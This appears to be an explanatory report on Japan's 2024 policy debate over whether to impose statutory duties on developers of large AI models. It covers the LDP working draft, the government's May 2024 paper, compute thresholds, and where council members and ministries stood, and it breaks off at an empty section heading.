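# Japan's 2024 debate on legal duties for large AI developers

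## Why did a law for large AI developers come up in Japan in early 2024?

In 2024 the Japanese government considered whether to impose legal duties on companies that develop large, high-risk AI models. Until then Japan had governed AI mainly through soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and codes that carry no legal penalty. Hard law, meaning binding statutes and regulations, covered AI only where a general statute applied, such as the criminal code or the data protection act. In February 2024 a group of legal experts working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) outlined a statute for developers of the most powerful models. In May a team of government officials wrote a paper on whether Japan needed such a law, but did not propose one. An expert study group took up the question in August, and on 28 May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a general law on AI that contains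 no penalties.

### Who decides what

The AI Strategy Council is a panel of outside experts that has advised the government since May 2023. A government chart from that month, *新たなＡＩの検討体制* ("New structure for examining AI"), lists eight members: four academics, one lawyer and the heads of three companies. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. The council contributes to the government's innovation strategy, its yearly economic policy guidelines and its position on international rules, but cannot make decisions itself. The *中間とりまとめ*, a 2025 interim report by the council and its study group, places the council below a standing conference of all cabinet ministers under the Chief Cabinet Secretary.

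The AI Strategy Team consists of officials. The record of its first meeting, on 24 April 2023, lists people from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, the ministries for communications, industry and education, the cybersecurity centre and the privacy regulator (AI Strategy Team, 2023). Hideki Murai led the team, at first as an adviser to the prime minister and by May 2024 as Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary. The team does the staff work and the council comments on it. At the council's first meeting, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the team, rather than the council, to speed up work on AI measures, as Jiji Press reported in *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」* (2023). Neither body can make a law, because the cabinet has to submit a bill and the Diet has to pass it.

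Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a history of Japanese AI policy, points out that only the communications and industry ministries have any real knowledge of AI technology. The Cabinet Office, which writes strategy for the whole government, borrows staff from them for short terms.

The LDP also had a say in legislation, because its policy committees by custom review government bills before the cabinet adopts them. Its project team on AI, led by the lawmaker Masaaki Taira, had been publishing recommendations since April 2023. The LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024) ("AI White Paper 2024") says the government had carried out nearly all of the team's first-year proposals, including the creation of the council and the officials' team. It also takes credit for the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which works out how to evaluate AI safety and which the government set up in February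 2024 after the team called for it in December. The party was assessing its own work, but a proposal from this team clearly had a good chance of reaching ministers.

### Why Japan had chosen guidelines

The AI Strategy Team gave three reasons for the existing policy in its May 2024 paper, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* ("Approach to an AI Regulatory System"). Japan is ageing and short of workers, and wants AI to fill part of the gap. Laws take time to write and bring into force, so they lag behind a technology that changes quickly. And "rule-based" regulation, which prescribes conduct in detail, may deter innovation. The alternative was a "goal-based" approach, in which the government sets aims and companies decide how to meet them.

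Ichikawa adds a cultural explanation: the Japanese public worries less than Western publics about future AI that might threaten humanity, and Japanese companies tend to follow official guidance even when it isn't binding. The second point is more useful because it explains how a voluntary code could work. Ichikawa also notes that guidelines often fail to reach small firms and that malicious actors ignore them. But cultural attitudes change slowly, so they cannot explain why a law came up in early 2024.

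The current form of the policy is the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and industry ministries published on 19 April 2024. The AI Strategy Council (2024) had approved this first version in writing, according to the minutes of its May meeting. The guidelines merged and updated several older sets and cover companies that develop, provide or use AI. Ten principles apply to all three groups: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. Each group also has its own further guidance. The ministries update the text over time, and their *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) dates the latest revision to 31 March 2026.

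For the most advanced systems, the guidelines borrow from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that Japan started during its 2023 presidency. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024) reports that G7 leaders ordered the work at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023 and, on 30 October, published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. A wider policy framework followed in December, and by May 2024 a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions supported the process.

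The G7 agreed on what AI developers should do but not on the consequences for failing to comply. As the LDP noted, each country could put the principles into law or rely on self-regulation. Japan chose guidelines, but it could later pass a law without breaching the G7 agreement, which it had itself brokered.

The officials' three reasons are also weaker objections to a law for developers than they may seem. Lag and over-detailed rules are problems of long, specific statutes. A short statute that named a few general duties and left the detail to standards would avoid most of both problems. The wish for wide adoption applies mainly to the many companies that use AI, whereas only a handful of companies train the largest models. Adoption could still suffer if those few companies withheld their products from Japan because of the law. Tonomura and the others who wrote the LDP draft designed it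 to avoid these objections.

### What Brussels and Washington asked of developers

According to *Japan Shifting AI Strategy* (Habuka, 2025), it seemed clear in early 2024 that the major developed economies were about to regulate AI. The LDP's project team followed this closely. Its white paper lists a session on foreign AI regulation in September 2023, a government briefing on the new US executive order in November, and a talk on European and American information law by Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, on 31 January 2024. Ikegai returned on 16 February as a co-author of a draft Japanese law.

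In December 2023, negotiators reached a deal on the EU's AI Act, which regulates uses of AI according to their risk, banning some and leaving others unregulated. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and disclose information about the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which is determined largely by the computing power used in training, must also evaluate their models, test them with simulated attacks, secure them against intruders, and report serious incidents and energy efficiency.

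The United States began with voluntary commitments, which seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 and eight more made in September. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 then added a legal duty for developers of very large "dual-use" models to report to the government. The order was addressed to federal agencies, but it imposed this duty using the president's powers under the Defense Production Act, a national security statute. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed reporting rules for American cloud companies whose foreign customers train such models.

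The EU act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. President Trump revoked the US order on 20 January 2025.

### The LDP draft

On 16 February 2024, five volunteers from a working group of the project team presented the outline of a "Basic Act on Promoting Responsible AI". They were Ikegai and the lawyers Keiji Tonomura (殿村), Atsushi Okada (岡田), Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano. Okada also sat on the government's AI Strategy Council, and some of the group later joined the government's study group. Their slides, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Working draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI", 2024), were a non-binding proposal to the party.

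The procedure begins with designation. The state names certain companies "specified AI foundation model developers" on the basis of the scale and purpose of their models. (A foundation model is one trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks.) A designated company must then set up the internal arrangements to do seven things:

1. Test the safety of AI in especially high-risk areas, both in-house and through outsiders, for example by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.
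2. Share information about risks with other companies and the government.
3. Invest in cybersecurity to protect unpublished weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.
4. Have third parties detect and report vulnerabilities.
5. Adopt a mechanism that tells users when generative AI is in use.
6. Publish the capabilities and limits of its AI.
7. Promote research on the risks that AI poses to society.

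The list comes almost directly from the American voluntary commitments. Tonomura and colleagues printed the two side by side, and only the eighth American commitment, to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, has no Japanese counterpart. The content would have been familiar to the fifteen companies that had signed in Washington, but making it compulsory was new.

The statute would state the duties only in general terms. Companies or industry associations would write and publish standards and codes that set details such as how often and how thoroughly to red-team. This approach, called co-regulation, had two models. One was the EU's practice of leaving technical detail to standards bodies. The other was Japan's law on the transparency of digital platforms, under which the industry ministry designates large online platforms, receives regular reports from them and publishes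 its assessment.

Supervision under the draft works in much the same way. Designated developers report regularly to the state or to a third party such as AISI. The state reviews the reports, may hear other interested parties, publishes the results and can demand corrections. If a developer neglects its duties, or if an incident occurs, officials can require further reports and inspect the premises. The draft also provides for administrative fines and criminal penalties, but the slides are inconsistent about what triggers them. The detailed page attaches penalties to breaches of the reporting duty or of government orders, while the summary page attaches them to breaches of "duties" and orders. A company that did too little red-teaming but reported this honestly could therefore be penalized at once under the summary page, but only if it then defied an order under the detailed page.

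*Publishing of a working draft* (2024), an English summary by Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, a Tokyo law firm's research arm, stressed that the draft was not meant to cover small models or startups. Unlike the EU's approach, it was also not meant to ban models or services because of their content.

The proposal left open whether it was necessary and acceptable to regulate developers of foundation models at all. It did not set the size threshold or decide how to measure size, though it mentioned parameters, training data and whether a model is general-purpose. It also did not settle whether companies would have to come forward or the state would designate them on its own initiative, whether the state could investigate in order to designate them, or whether the law would cover only models used in services offered in Japan. The level of the fines, the cases that would merit prosecution,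 the need for certification and the starting date were also left to be decided later.

The threshold also mattered politically, because the same party wanted the government to support Japanese companies building their own foundation models. A low threshold would have put some of those companies under supervision alongside OpenAI and Google.

BSA, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Salesforce, responded on 11 April. BSA (2024) supported the aims and welcomed co-regulation, but urged caution about any legal definition of "frontier" or foundation models, since their capabilities keep changing. It wanted the law to focus on high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs, credit or medical treatment, and to divide responsibility between those who build a system and those who deploy it. It warned that broad reporting duties would overwhelm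 regulators with documents and expose trade secrets. It also asked the LDP to drop outside testing and third-party vulnerability reports from the duties, arguing that internal teams could do the testing and that no mature standards for AI audits existed.

The point about audit standards was fair in 2024. The objection to outside testing is harder to accept at face value, because Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce had all signed the White House commitments, which include external red-teaming. Companies may reasonably promise things they do not want a regulator to enforce, but in that case they are objecting more to legal compulsion than to the testing itself.

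### Two scenarios for a Japan without a law

Tonomura and colleagues argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving from soft law to hard law, and asked what would happen if Japan alone stayed behind. This was somewhat exaggerated. China had had binding rules for generative AI services since August 2023, but the United States had little hard law beyond a reporting duty, and Congress had passed no general AI statute. The comparison also left out Britain, whose government, according to the communications ministry, had said it would not write strict new rules like the EU's for the time being.

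In the first scenario, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process and similar frameworks offers a service in Japan that runs on its own frontier model. The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data, security or handling of information, so it cannot assess the risk, which may extend to economic security.

The ignorance in this scenario is plausible, but the draft probably would not fix it. Officials must learn how large the company's model is before they can designate the company, and the power to investigate was among the points left open. If the company has no office or assets in Japan, inspectors have no premises to visit there and fines are hard to collect. The AI Strategy Team conceded in May that enforcement against developers who ignore the rules is difficult in cyberspace, and suggested looking at measures against the provision or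 use of their AI within Japan. Such measures would make the law somewhat easier to enforce, since officials can act against Japanese intermediaries and customers, but the February draft contains none. A model that anyone can download and run would be even harder to control.

In the second scenario, a large American company voluntarily shares some information with the Japanese government in normal times, in the spirit of the Hiroshima process. When something goes wrong, the company responds first to the European and American authorities, which have legal powers, and gives them the details. The Japanese government receives less information, and later, while the damage spreads in Japan.

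The draft would probably have helped here. Large Western companies have subsidiaries, customers and reputations in Japan, and a duty to answer the Japanese government would give its questions legal force too. How much priority companies would give those questions depends on the penalties, which the draft did not set. For comparison, it cited the EU's maximum of 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. That maximum applies to banned uses of AI, while the EU AI Act's ceiling for developers of general-purpose models is 15 million euros or 3 per cent. The LDP also wanted a high-level network linking AISI with its foreign counterparts, which needed no statute. The network could pass on some of the same information if those institutes had it and were free to share it.

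Both scenarios are hypothetical. The slides mention no occasion on which a developer had refused the Japanese government information, and they compare Japan mainly with other governments. This lends some support to Ichikawa's view that the party was less concerned with reducing risks in Japan than with avoiding criticism for inadequate legislation if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world. That view goes a little too far, since the second scenario is about harm in Japan, and the draft's stated purpose is to protect citizens' rights while promoting innovation. But it fits the evidence better than the Reuters story *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, in which Sugiyama and Komiya described the plan as a response to problems such as disinformation and the infringement of rights. Of the seven duties, only the one about telling users that generative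 AI is in use directly concerns disinformation, and none deals specifically with copyright.

### From the draft to a "minimum necessary" framework

The project team published its white paper on 11 April 2024, the same day as BSA's letter. The paper's theme was that Japan should become the most AI-friendly country in the world, and most of it covers adoption, research, computing power and data. On governance, the LDP put the guidelines first. It wanted Japanese policy to be based on companies voluntarily and continuously assessing and reducing their risks. It said the government should then create a "minimum necessary" legal framework for AI models that carry extremely high risk, taking the working group's draft into account.

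The party's later document kept the idea of a law but narrowed its reach. The February draft selected developers by the scale and purpose of their models, while the later document refers to extreme risk, a stricter but vaguer test. Its main text mentions minimum obligations on safety and transparency instead of the draft's seven duties. Inspections, fines and prosecutions appear only in an annex that reproduces the draft's outline. The party left the lawyers' open questions to government officials, asking for a thorough examination of the law's scope and the content of the duties in light of developments abroad and the Hiroshima process.

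Even the document's commitment to legislation is firmer in some passages than in others. The opening chapter says that Japan needs to *consider* minimum legal measures for AI with extremely large risks. The chapter on safety calls minimum legal duties necessary, and the formal recommendation tells the government to put a framework in place, so a minister could have cited the document to support either considering a law or introducing one. Since November 2023, the officials who received it had already been studying foreign AI law and ways to make companies follow the guidelines, and they brought their own paper to the AI Strategy Council on 22 May.

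## What did the government's May 2024 paper say?

The AI Strategy Team's paper grew out of research that the Cabinet Office proposed on 7 November 2023, a week after the G7 published its code of conduct. The proposal, *AI事業者ガイドライン等の行動規範の履行確保及びAI利用の促進の検討について（案）* ("Draft on examining compliance with codes of conduct and the promotion of AI use"), was to study how Japan could get companies to follow the G7 code and its own forthcoming guidelines. The options for developers included self-declaration, certification, outside audits and an exchange of safety information with the government. The proposal listed large AI systems separately because much of society might come to depend on them. The Cabinet Office commissioned the research from outside and wanted results by the end of March 2024. Sanae Takaichi, the minister for science and technology policy, told the AI Strategy Council on 22 May that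 the research had covered foreign law and fields such as finance, transport and medicine.

The AI Strategy Team gave two reasons for the survey. Some people, whom it did not name, had argued that self-regulation might not reduce risk enough, and others that healthy competition might actually need suitable rules. A council member had made a similar point at the November meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), which do not name speakers. The member said that foreign companies' Japanese branches largely follow their head offices, so it was unclear how far they could go on transparency, and transparency might end up being covered by law. The member hoped for evidence from a large number of interviews.

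The paper cites no interviews and gives no figure for how many companies follow voluntary codes. It could hardly have measured compliance with the AI Guidelines for Business, which came out after the survey's deadline. So in May 2024 it was still unproven whether self-regulation works or falls short.

### The five boxes

The May 2024 paper divided companies into two groups, developers and those that provide or use AI, and split each group in two by impact and risk. A fifth category covered the government as a buyer of AI and an investigator of its risks.

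| Box | What the team suggested |
|---|---|
| 1. High-risk developers, such as those of large foundation models | Consider whether a law should supplement the guidelines |
| 2. Low-risk developers | Avoid regulation, since many are startups or researchers; rely on guidelines and perhaps product certification |
| 3. High-risk providers and users | Apply the laws of each sector; where a sector has none, use the guidelines while discussion of safety standards continues |
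| 4. Low-risk providers and users | Rely on guidelines; encourage companies to publish AI governance policies and private bodies to certify them |
| 5. Government | Buy and use AI responsibly, as its standards influence other buyers; collect information on risks; consider action against AI that people are likely to misuse |

The team based the grid on foreign systems and presented it as one possible way to organise the discussion. The team did not settle how to distinguish high risk from low risk, or how to define a developer, a provider and a user. The diagram also includes online platforms, outside the numbered boxes, as responsible for dealing with harmful content.

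Most of the paper's concrete material concerns box 3. The health minister must approve the riskiest medical devices, with or without AI, on the basis of clinical data, and the doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. The transport authorities check a self-driving system against safety standards for the conditions it is designed to drive in. Some employers let AI screen video interviews, but people review the candidates it rejects. Card lenders may use AI to estimate what a customer can afford, but not by methods that risk unfair discrimination.

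The ministries were not considering new rules for hiring or critical infrastructure, because AI only supported human decisions in those areas. The team thought they would have to consider them if AI began to replace human judgement. This is a sensible trigger but hard to observe, because a recruiter who accepts nearly every AI recommendation is still formally making the decision. The team also made one of the paper's few firm promises, which was that the Cabinet Office would survey how operators of critical infrastructure use AI and manage its risks, and report the results to the council.

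For developers in general, the team suggested an option between guidelines and law. The government could support model development and supply data, and in return ask developers to follow the guidelines and disclose an outline of their AI and their governance policies. This would give companies a reason to follow the guidelines without a statute, but only if they want the help. A Japanese startup might accept such terms in return for subsidised computing, but the government would have much less influence over OpenAI or Google.

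### A law for high-risk developers

The argument for treating box 1 separately is about where it is practical to act. The AI Strategy Team mentioned security, incident handling and "systemic" risks (an EU term for wide-reaching dangers specific to the most advanced models). It added that risks are hard to deal with once many companies provide and use a model, and that when anyone in the country may be a user, one effective approach is to make demands of the big developers and platforms. This is the paper's best argument for a law, because a fault in a foundation model can carry over into every product built on it, and a small company that rents access to the model can do little to find or repair the fault.

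The purpose of such a law would be to protect people's lives, freedom, property and basic rights by making AI safe and reliable. The team also wanted to consider criminal misuse, economic security and the management of "dual-use" AI, which has both civilian and military uses. It suggested no rule on competition, one of the two original reasons for the survey, and said only that the government should keep watching it.

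The team was considering two kinds of duty for developers, setting up internal arrangements for managing risk and disclosing information. Following the Hiroshima AI Process, developers would assess a model's risks, take steps to reduce them, and inform the other companies concerned. These duties were much less specific than the seven in the LDP draft. The team did not say whether developers would also have to inform the government or the public, or report incidents.

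According to the team, the EU and the United States also focused on internal arrangements and disclosure and avoided detailed rules of conduct. This fairly describes the American reporting duty but understates what the EU requires. The team's own summary of the EU law includes model evaluations, simulated attacks and cybersecurity, all of which a developer has to do, even if it has freedom in how to do them.

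The law would have to cover foreign companies, since it would do little to protect people in Japan if it exempted the AI that foreign firms supply there. The officials wrote this more firmly than almost anything else about the law's scope. Covering foreign companies also follows from basing the law on international rules. If Japan used the Hiroshima code, foreign developers, at least those from G7 countries, would face duties that their own governments had already endorsed. The team wanted any remaining differences from other countries' rules to be clear and explained, so that startups and foreign companies could do business in Japan with confidence.

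The team favoured co-regulation, which it described as an alternative to both private self-regulation and direct state regulation. A statute would set out the basic duties on risk and information. Government and industry would then write the details together, as guidelines or standards, in a specialist body such as AISI. This would let the body revise a test for dangerous capabilities within months, without waiting for the Diet to amend the statute.

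The LDP draft had left standards to companies and industry associations. The officials' version gave the state a larger role in writing them, but how much larger is unclear. In the full paper, a public-private body works out the details of how the rules operate, while in the team's summary slides, marked as provisional, the body operates the regulation itself. AISI would be a drafting committee under the first version and closer to a regulator under the second, although it was only three months old and had been created to develop evaluation methods. Neither document specifies who would order a developer to comply or what would happen if the developer refused.

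### Where to draw the line

Any such law has to define a high-risk developer, and the simplest test is the amount of computation used to train a model. This is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. Two footnotes in the paper give the foreign thresholds. The EU's threshold for models with systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations. The American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations until the Commerce Department could write a fuller definition.

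The footnotes also put the training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI had not published the number, and the officials gave it only as what people say. Dividing it by each threshold shows how far apart the two tests are:

- EU: 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁵ = 2. The model is at twice the threshold, so the stricter duties apply.
- United States: 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁶ = 0.2. The model is at a fifth of the threshold, so the duty to report does not apply.

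On this estimate, OpenAI would have needed more than five times as much computation for GPT-4 to reach the American threshold. A Japanese law would therefore have covered GPT-4 if it used the European threshold, but not if it used the American one.

The American order had a second, lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequence data such as DNA. A biological model trained with the same 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have been at 200 times that threshold. The team described the American system as based on model size and the European one as also considering use and risk. But the lower threshold for biology was an adjustment for risk, and the order's definition also mentioned high performance at tasks that threaten security or public health. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model above the EU's threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the European Commission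 can also designate models below it.

The team doubted that size alone was a good test. It wrote that as the technology develops, a model's size may no longer reflect its performance, which makes risk hard to quantify. If developers learn to get better performance from the same amount of computation, a model below a size threshold can match an older one above it. The team therefore wanted to consider a model's size together with its use and other factors.

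Events soon supported this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted wide attention in Japan with a model that Habuka, writing for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes as small and cheap for its performance (*New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, 2025). A fixed threshold can also start to cover ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, a problem the team did not discuss. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it.

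Still, a company can work out before training whether it will cross a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, whereas under the team's broader test it cannot know in advance how an official will weigh size, purpose and risk. The team asked for any hard law to be clear, but the test it preferred in the same paper would make it less clear what the law covers. The EU's approach is a reasonable compromise, because it presumes that models above the threshold pose systemic risk and also lets regulators designate others.

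### The objections and how far the team answered them

The May paper gives arguments both for and against legislation, usually as points that people have made or might make. The team had a good answer to concerns about the speed of the technology, which was co-regulation combined with regular reviews of the rules.

The team said less about cost. Companies would have to pay to comply, and the prospect of liability might discourage them from starting projects. On the other side, the team claimed that rules make people feel safer about AI and so increase its use. Both effects may be real, but the developer pays for compliance while much of the benefit of public trust goes to other companies, including competitors. The team did not estimate either effect. Its main protection against excessive cost was to exempt low-risk developers, but it had not defined which developers were low-risk.

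Enforcement was the weakest point. The team had no full answer to the difficulty of enforcing rules in cyberspace. It suggested measures against providing or using non-compliant AI in Japan, but did not say what they might be or who would carry them out. Close cooperation between countries would help only where the other government is willing. The enforcement problem also weakens the argument from fair competition, because a law that some companies can ignore at little risk puts careful companies that pay to comply at a disadvantage.

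In the closing pages, the team discussed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. It expected the opacity of AI to make this more likely, because officials who cannot see how a model works must rely on its developer to explain it. To counter this, the team proposed using private-sector expertise in enforcement and gathering specialists in a public-private body such as AISI, whether or not Japan passed a law.

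Specialists on the government's side would help with this problem because they can check what a developer tells them. But borrowing experts from the industry may increase the dependence that leads to capture, especially if the same body writes the standards with developers and then helps to apply them. The paper contains no rules on conflicts of interest and does not separate those who write the standards from those who enforce them, though either measure would reduce the risk.

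### Misuse and disinformation

A law for the largest developers would do little about fraudsters who use small models, and the team dealt with this misuse separately. It said that when misuse of an AI system causes harm, or probably will, the government or a related agency should investigate where necessary, publish its findings and warn the public. The precedent is in cybersecurity, where the Information-technology Promotion Agency, the public body that houses AISI, investigates software vulnerabilities under an existing statute and publishes the steps that companies or users should take. The team proposed considering a similar system at AISI and any legal measures it might need.

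The full paper and the summary slides also differ here. The paper reports that some people want the government to be able to order improvements and name the companies responsible, while the slides say the government should do so where necessary. The slides therefore make officials seem more ready to use legal powers than the paper does.

The team looked mainly to technology and platforms to counter disinformation. Developers can watermark AI-generated content, publishers can attach a record of where their material comes from, and platforms can detect and label what AI has made. The Diet had passed a law that same month requiring large platforms to respond faster to illegal and harmful content and disclose more about how they handle it. A communications ministry panel was due to report on further measures in the summer. The team also mentioned a possible duty to label deepfakes, as in the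 EU, and a Japanese counterpart to the Munich accord, under which large technology companies had agreed to act against deceptive AI content in elections. It left copyright and other intellectual property to panels already working on them.

### Did the officials want a law?

For high-risk developers, the paper's Japanese wording leaves open whether a law is needed. It reads 法制度の要否の検討が考えられる, or "one could consider examining whether a legal system is needed". The word 要否 (*yōhi*) combines the characters for "need" and "not", so it covers both answers. The same word appears in an earlier passage on whether to require developers of large general-purpose models to have internal arrangements and make disclosures. The paper also discusses a law's purpose, its use of co-regulation and its exposure to regulatory capture in conditional terms, such as "if a system is introduced".

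One sentence goes further, stating that Japan, while making the most of soft law, needs to consider the form of the "necessary legal regulation" (必要な法的規制) for AI used in high-risk ways or likely to lead to crime or violations of rights. The Japanese phrase can mean either regulation already judged necessary or whatever regulation proves necessary, so the sentence does not establish that the officials had accepted the need for a law. It also concerns dangerous uses, which changes to existing laws might cover. The team wrote that before applying hard law, the government should establish why it is necessary and whether it is fair. The paper does not include that assessment, which suggests that its purpose was not to recommend a law.

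Press reports before the meeting varied in how accurately they described the paper. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japanese government drafts basic AI regulation policies* (2024) accurately described a draft of it as a plan to *consider* legal disclosure duties for major developers. On 1 May, Allan's *Japan Mulls Regulations for AI Development, Nikkei Says* (2024) had relayed a report by the business newspaper Nikkei that fines were possible and that the government aimed to submit a bill in 2025. Some officials may have had such plans, but the paper proposes no fines and gives no timetable for a bill. Habuka later wrote for CSIS that both the LDP draft and the officials' paper "recommended" new regulation of large foundation models, which is right about the draft but too strong about the paper.

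## Where did the council's members and the ministries stand?

The AI Strategy Council discussed the officials' paper on 22 May 2024, and its minutes record no objection. This gives little indication of whether members supported a law on large developers, because the officials had only raised the question of whether Japan needed one, and a member could agree with the paper and still favour either answer. In their statements to the council in May and August 2024, the ministries neither called for such a law nor ruled one out.

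### Forty minutes on 22 May

The meeting ran from 15:30 to 16:10. According to the council's minutes, seven of the eight members attended. Two ministers spoke, and two others submitted written remarks to save time. Presentations followed on AI strategy, the use of AI in Japanese industry, and the May paper. The members commented on the strategy and industry documents before turning to the paper's legal question, so they can't have had much time to argue about it.

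The minutes summarise eight comments on the paper without naming the speakers. Four state agreement outright, and one of those adds only that the paper was well put together. None says whether Japan needs a law for large developers.

The most substantial comment came from a member who expected some criticism of the paper's general direction, which was to use soft law as far as possible while considering legal rules for high-risk AI. The member thought most of this criticism would arise because people were arguing about different things, and that the debate would become more constructive once they worked out what "high risk" meant and what kind of legal rule would suit it. Clearer terms would help people who have different systems in mind, such as a recruitment tool and GPT-4, but wouldn't remove every disagreement. The software association BSA and the lawyers behind the LDP draft both knew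 what outside testing was, and still disagreed about whether to require it.

Two other members took up the call for a sharper debate. One said that officials might have to adjust their interpretation as new uses of AI appeared. The other wanted the government to combine soft law with incentives, by explaining why companies should follow the guidelines and what they would gain. Companies might then see compliance as a social expectation, and could consult officials where the text was unclear. Two further comments were that industry associations should help make the rules effective and that Japan needed a system suited to its own society.

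All of this is compatible with having no statute. The last remark, that companies should not have to do business in a legal grey area, comes closest to asking for firmer rules. Guidelines can't fully solve that problem, since a company that follows them may still lose in court. But a law on large developers wouldn't solve it for most companies either. A firm that wants to know whether its chatbot infringes copyright needs an interpretation of copyright law, not a duty on OpenAI to manage risk. The wish for certainty also conflicts somewhat with the suggestion that officials should keep adjusting their interpretation, and the members don't seem to have discussed this conflict.

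Some earlier comments on the strategy documents were also relevant to the legal question. One member warned that regulatory capture would become a greater danger as policy grew more specific, and wanted AISI and other public bodies to recruit more experts. Another said that Japan would need domestic arrangements if it joined the Council of Europe's AI treaty, adopted five days earlier. That could be a reason to legislate regardless of the risks of large models. A third noticed how often the strategy documents promised to "consider" things, worried that the media would accuse the government of considering forever, and advised officials to show work in progress.

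Murai, who led the team that wrote the paper, closed the meeting. He spoke mostly about Japan's weakness in developing and using AI, and contrasted it with OpenAI, which had announced the video generator Sora in February and the voice-capable GPT-4o in May. On the legal question, he promised to keep studying what system Japan should have while listening to academics, businesses, users and others. He gave no date and did not mention a bill.

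Two members had made their views known elsewhere. Atsushi Okada had co-written the LDP draft, so he had at least been willing to design a statute. Matsuo, the chair, had given the council a list of topics in December 2023, *AI戦略会議の今後の課題（案）* ("Future issues for the AI Strategy Council, draft"). He suggested looking at concrete ways to make companies follow the guidelines, "including institutional arrangements", and at a system for disclosing safety information about advanced AI. The Japanese term (制度整備) can cover legislation, but also milder measures such as certification. By 4 April 2024, at a roundtable published in the Japan Economic Foundation's magazine, he sounded content with the existing policy. He said the EU was regulating strongly and the United States was concentrating on innovation, while Japan and Britain were striking a balance.

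### The ministries in May and August

Sanae Takaichi, the Cabinet Office minister in charge of AI policy, gave no opinion on a law in May. She introduced the paper as one of the important issues of the day and asked the members to speak frankly. On 2 August, she told a joint meeting of the council and the new study group on AI law that Japan had responded flexibly through guidelines but now had to examine its system, including whether it needed a law (minutes in Cabinet Office, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2024).

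The AI Strategy Team had already written in May that the need for duties on developers of large general-purpose models required examination, so this was a smaller step than it may look. But now a minister, Takaichi, said so herself and gave reasons. She said that Europe and America were combining hard and soft law, and that in several surveys, which she didn't name, many people in Japan and other countries had said AI needed some kind of regulation. Those answers are weak evidence for a law aimed at a few developers, because people who want "some kind" of regulation may be thinking of fake videos or lost jobs.

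The economy ministry (METI) put the guidelines first in both May and August. In May its parliamentary vice-minister, Taku Ishii, wrote that the ministry wanted to balance innovation with "discipline" and would start by promoting the guidelines, so that every business could use AI in a way that matched the risk. The minister, Ken Saito, repeated this almost word for word in August. Both also promised that the ministry would contribute actively to the study of a system for governing AI, so METI was not refusing to discuss a law.

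METI had two likely reasons for its preference. It had published the guidelines with the communications ministry only a month before the May meeting, so it had hardly had time to see whether they worked. It was also funding a programme called GENIAC to speed up the development of generative AI in Japan, and a law with a low threshold might have covered some of the developers it supported.

At the April roundtable, Chizuru Suga, who ran METI's digital economy division, said the guidelines had come out of a mailing list where more than a hundred experts discussed risks with officials from the two ministries. She wanted companies and countries to pool what they learned about risks, and said the government was building a platform and writing guidance for this. This is a sensible approach for a country with few leading developers of its own, but it works only if foreign developers are willing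 to share what they learn.

The communications ministry was mainly concerned with international rules and disinformation. Its minister, Matsumoto, said in May that countries' rules have to work together because AI crosses borders. In August he reported that the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process had grown to 53 countries and regions. He was more willing to consider legal measures on disinformation than METI was on AI in general. The ministry was preparing a package for the summer that might include changes to the rules, and he said in May that it would weigh them against freedom of expression. In August he said the ministry would, where necessary, ask large platforms to follow the new law on harmful content before it took effect.

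Those measures mostly targeted the companies that spread content. A law can require a platform to remove a fake advertisement quickly whether or not the developer of the underlying model has any legal duties. On AI law more broadly, Matsumoto said only that his ministry would consider further steps in light of the study group's discussions.

The Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital services, spoke mainly about AI in public offices. It had let ministries test several generative models on a secure platform, and in May it said it planned to work out how ministries should buy such systems. By August it had published a guidebook on the risks of text-generating AI and was aiming to revise the government's internal rules on tools such as ChatGPT in the autumn. It was also working with METI on the risks and quality requirements that officials should consider when they buy AI. This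 work had more to do with developers' duties than the agency suggested, because a purchasing contract can bind companies that want to sell to the government, though not others, without a new statute.

The education ministry also submitted a statement in August, but it took no position on a law. The statement covered research into making generative models more transparent and reliable, AI models for science, robots, and the use of generative AI in schools.

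Each ministry talked mostly about the programmes it already ran. None offered to supervise large developers, although a law with reporting duties would have needed an authority to read the reports and act on them.

### Who in the government opposed strict rules?

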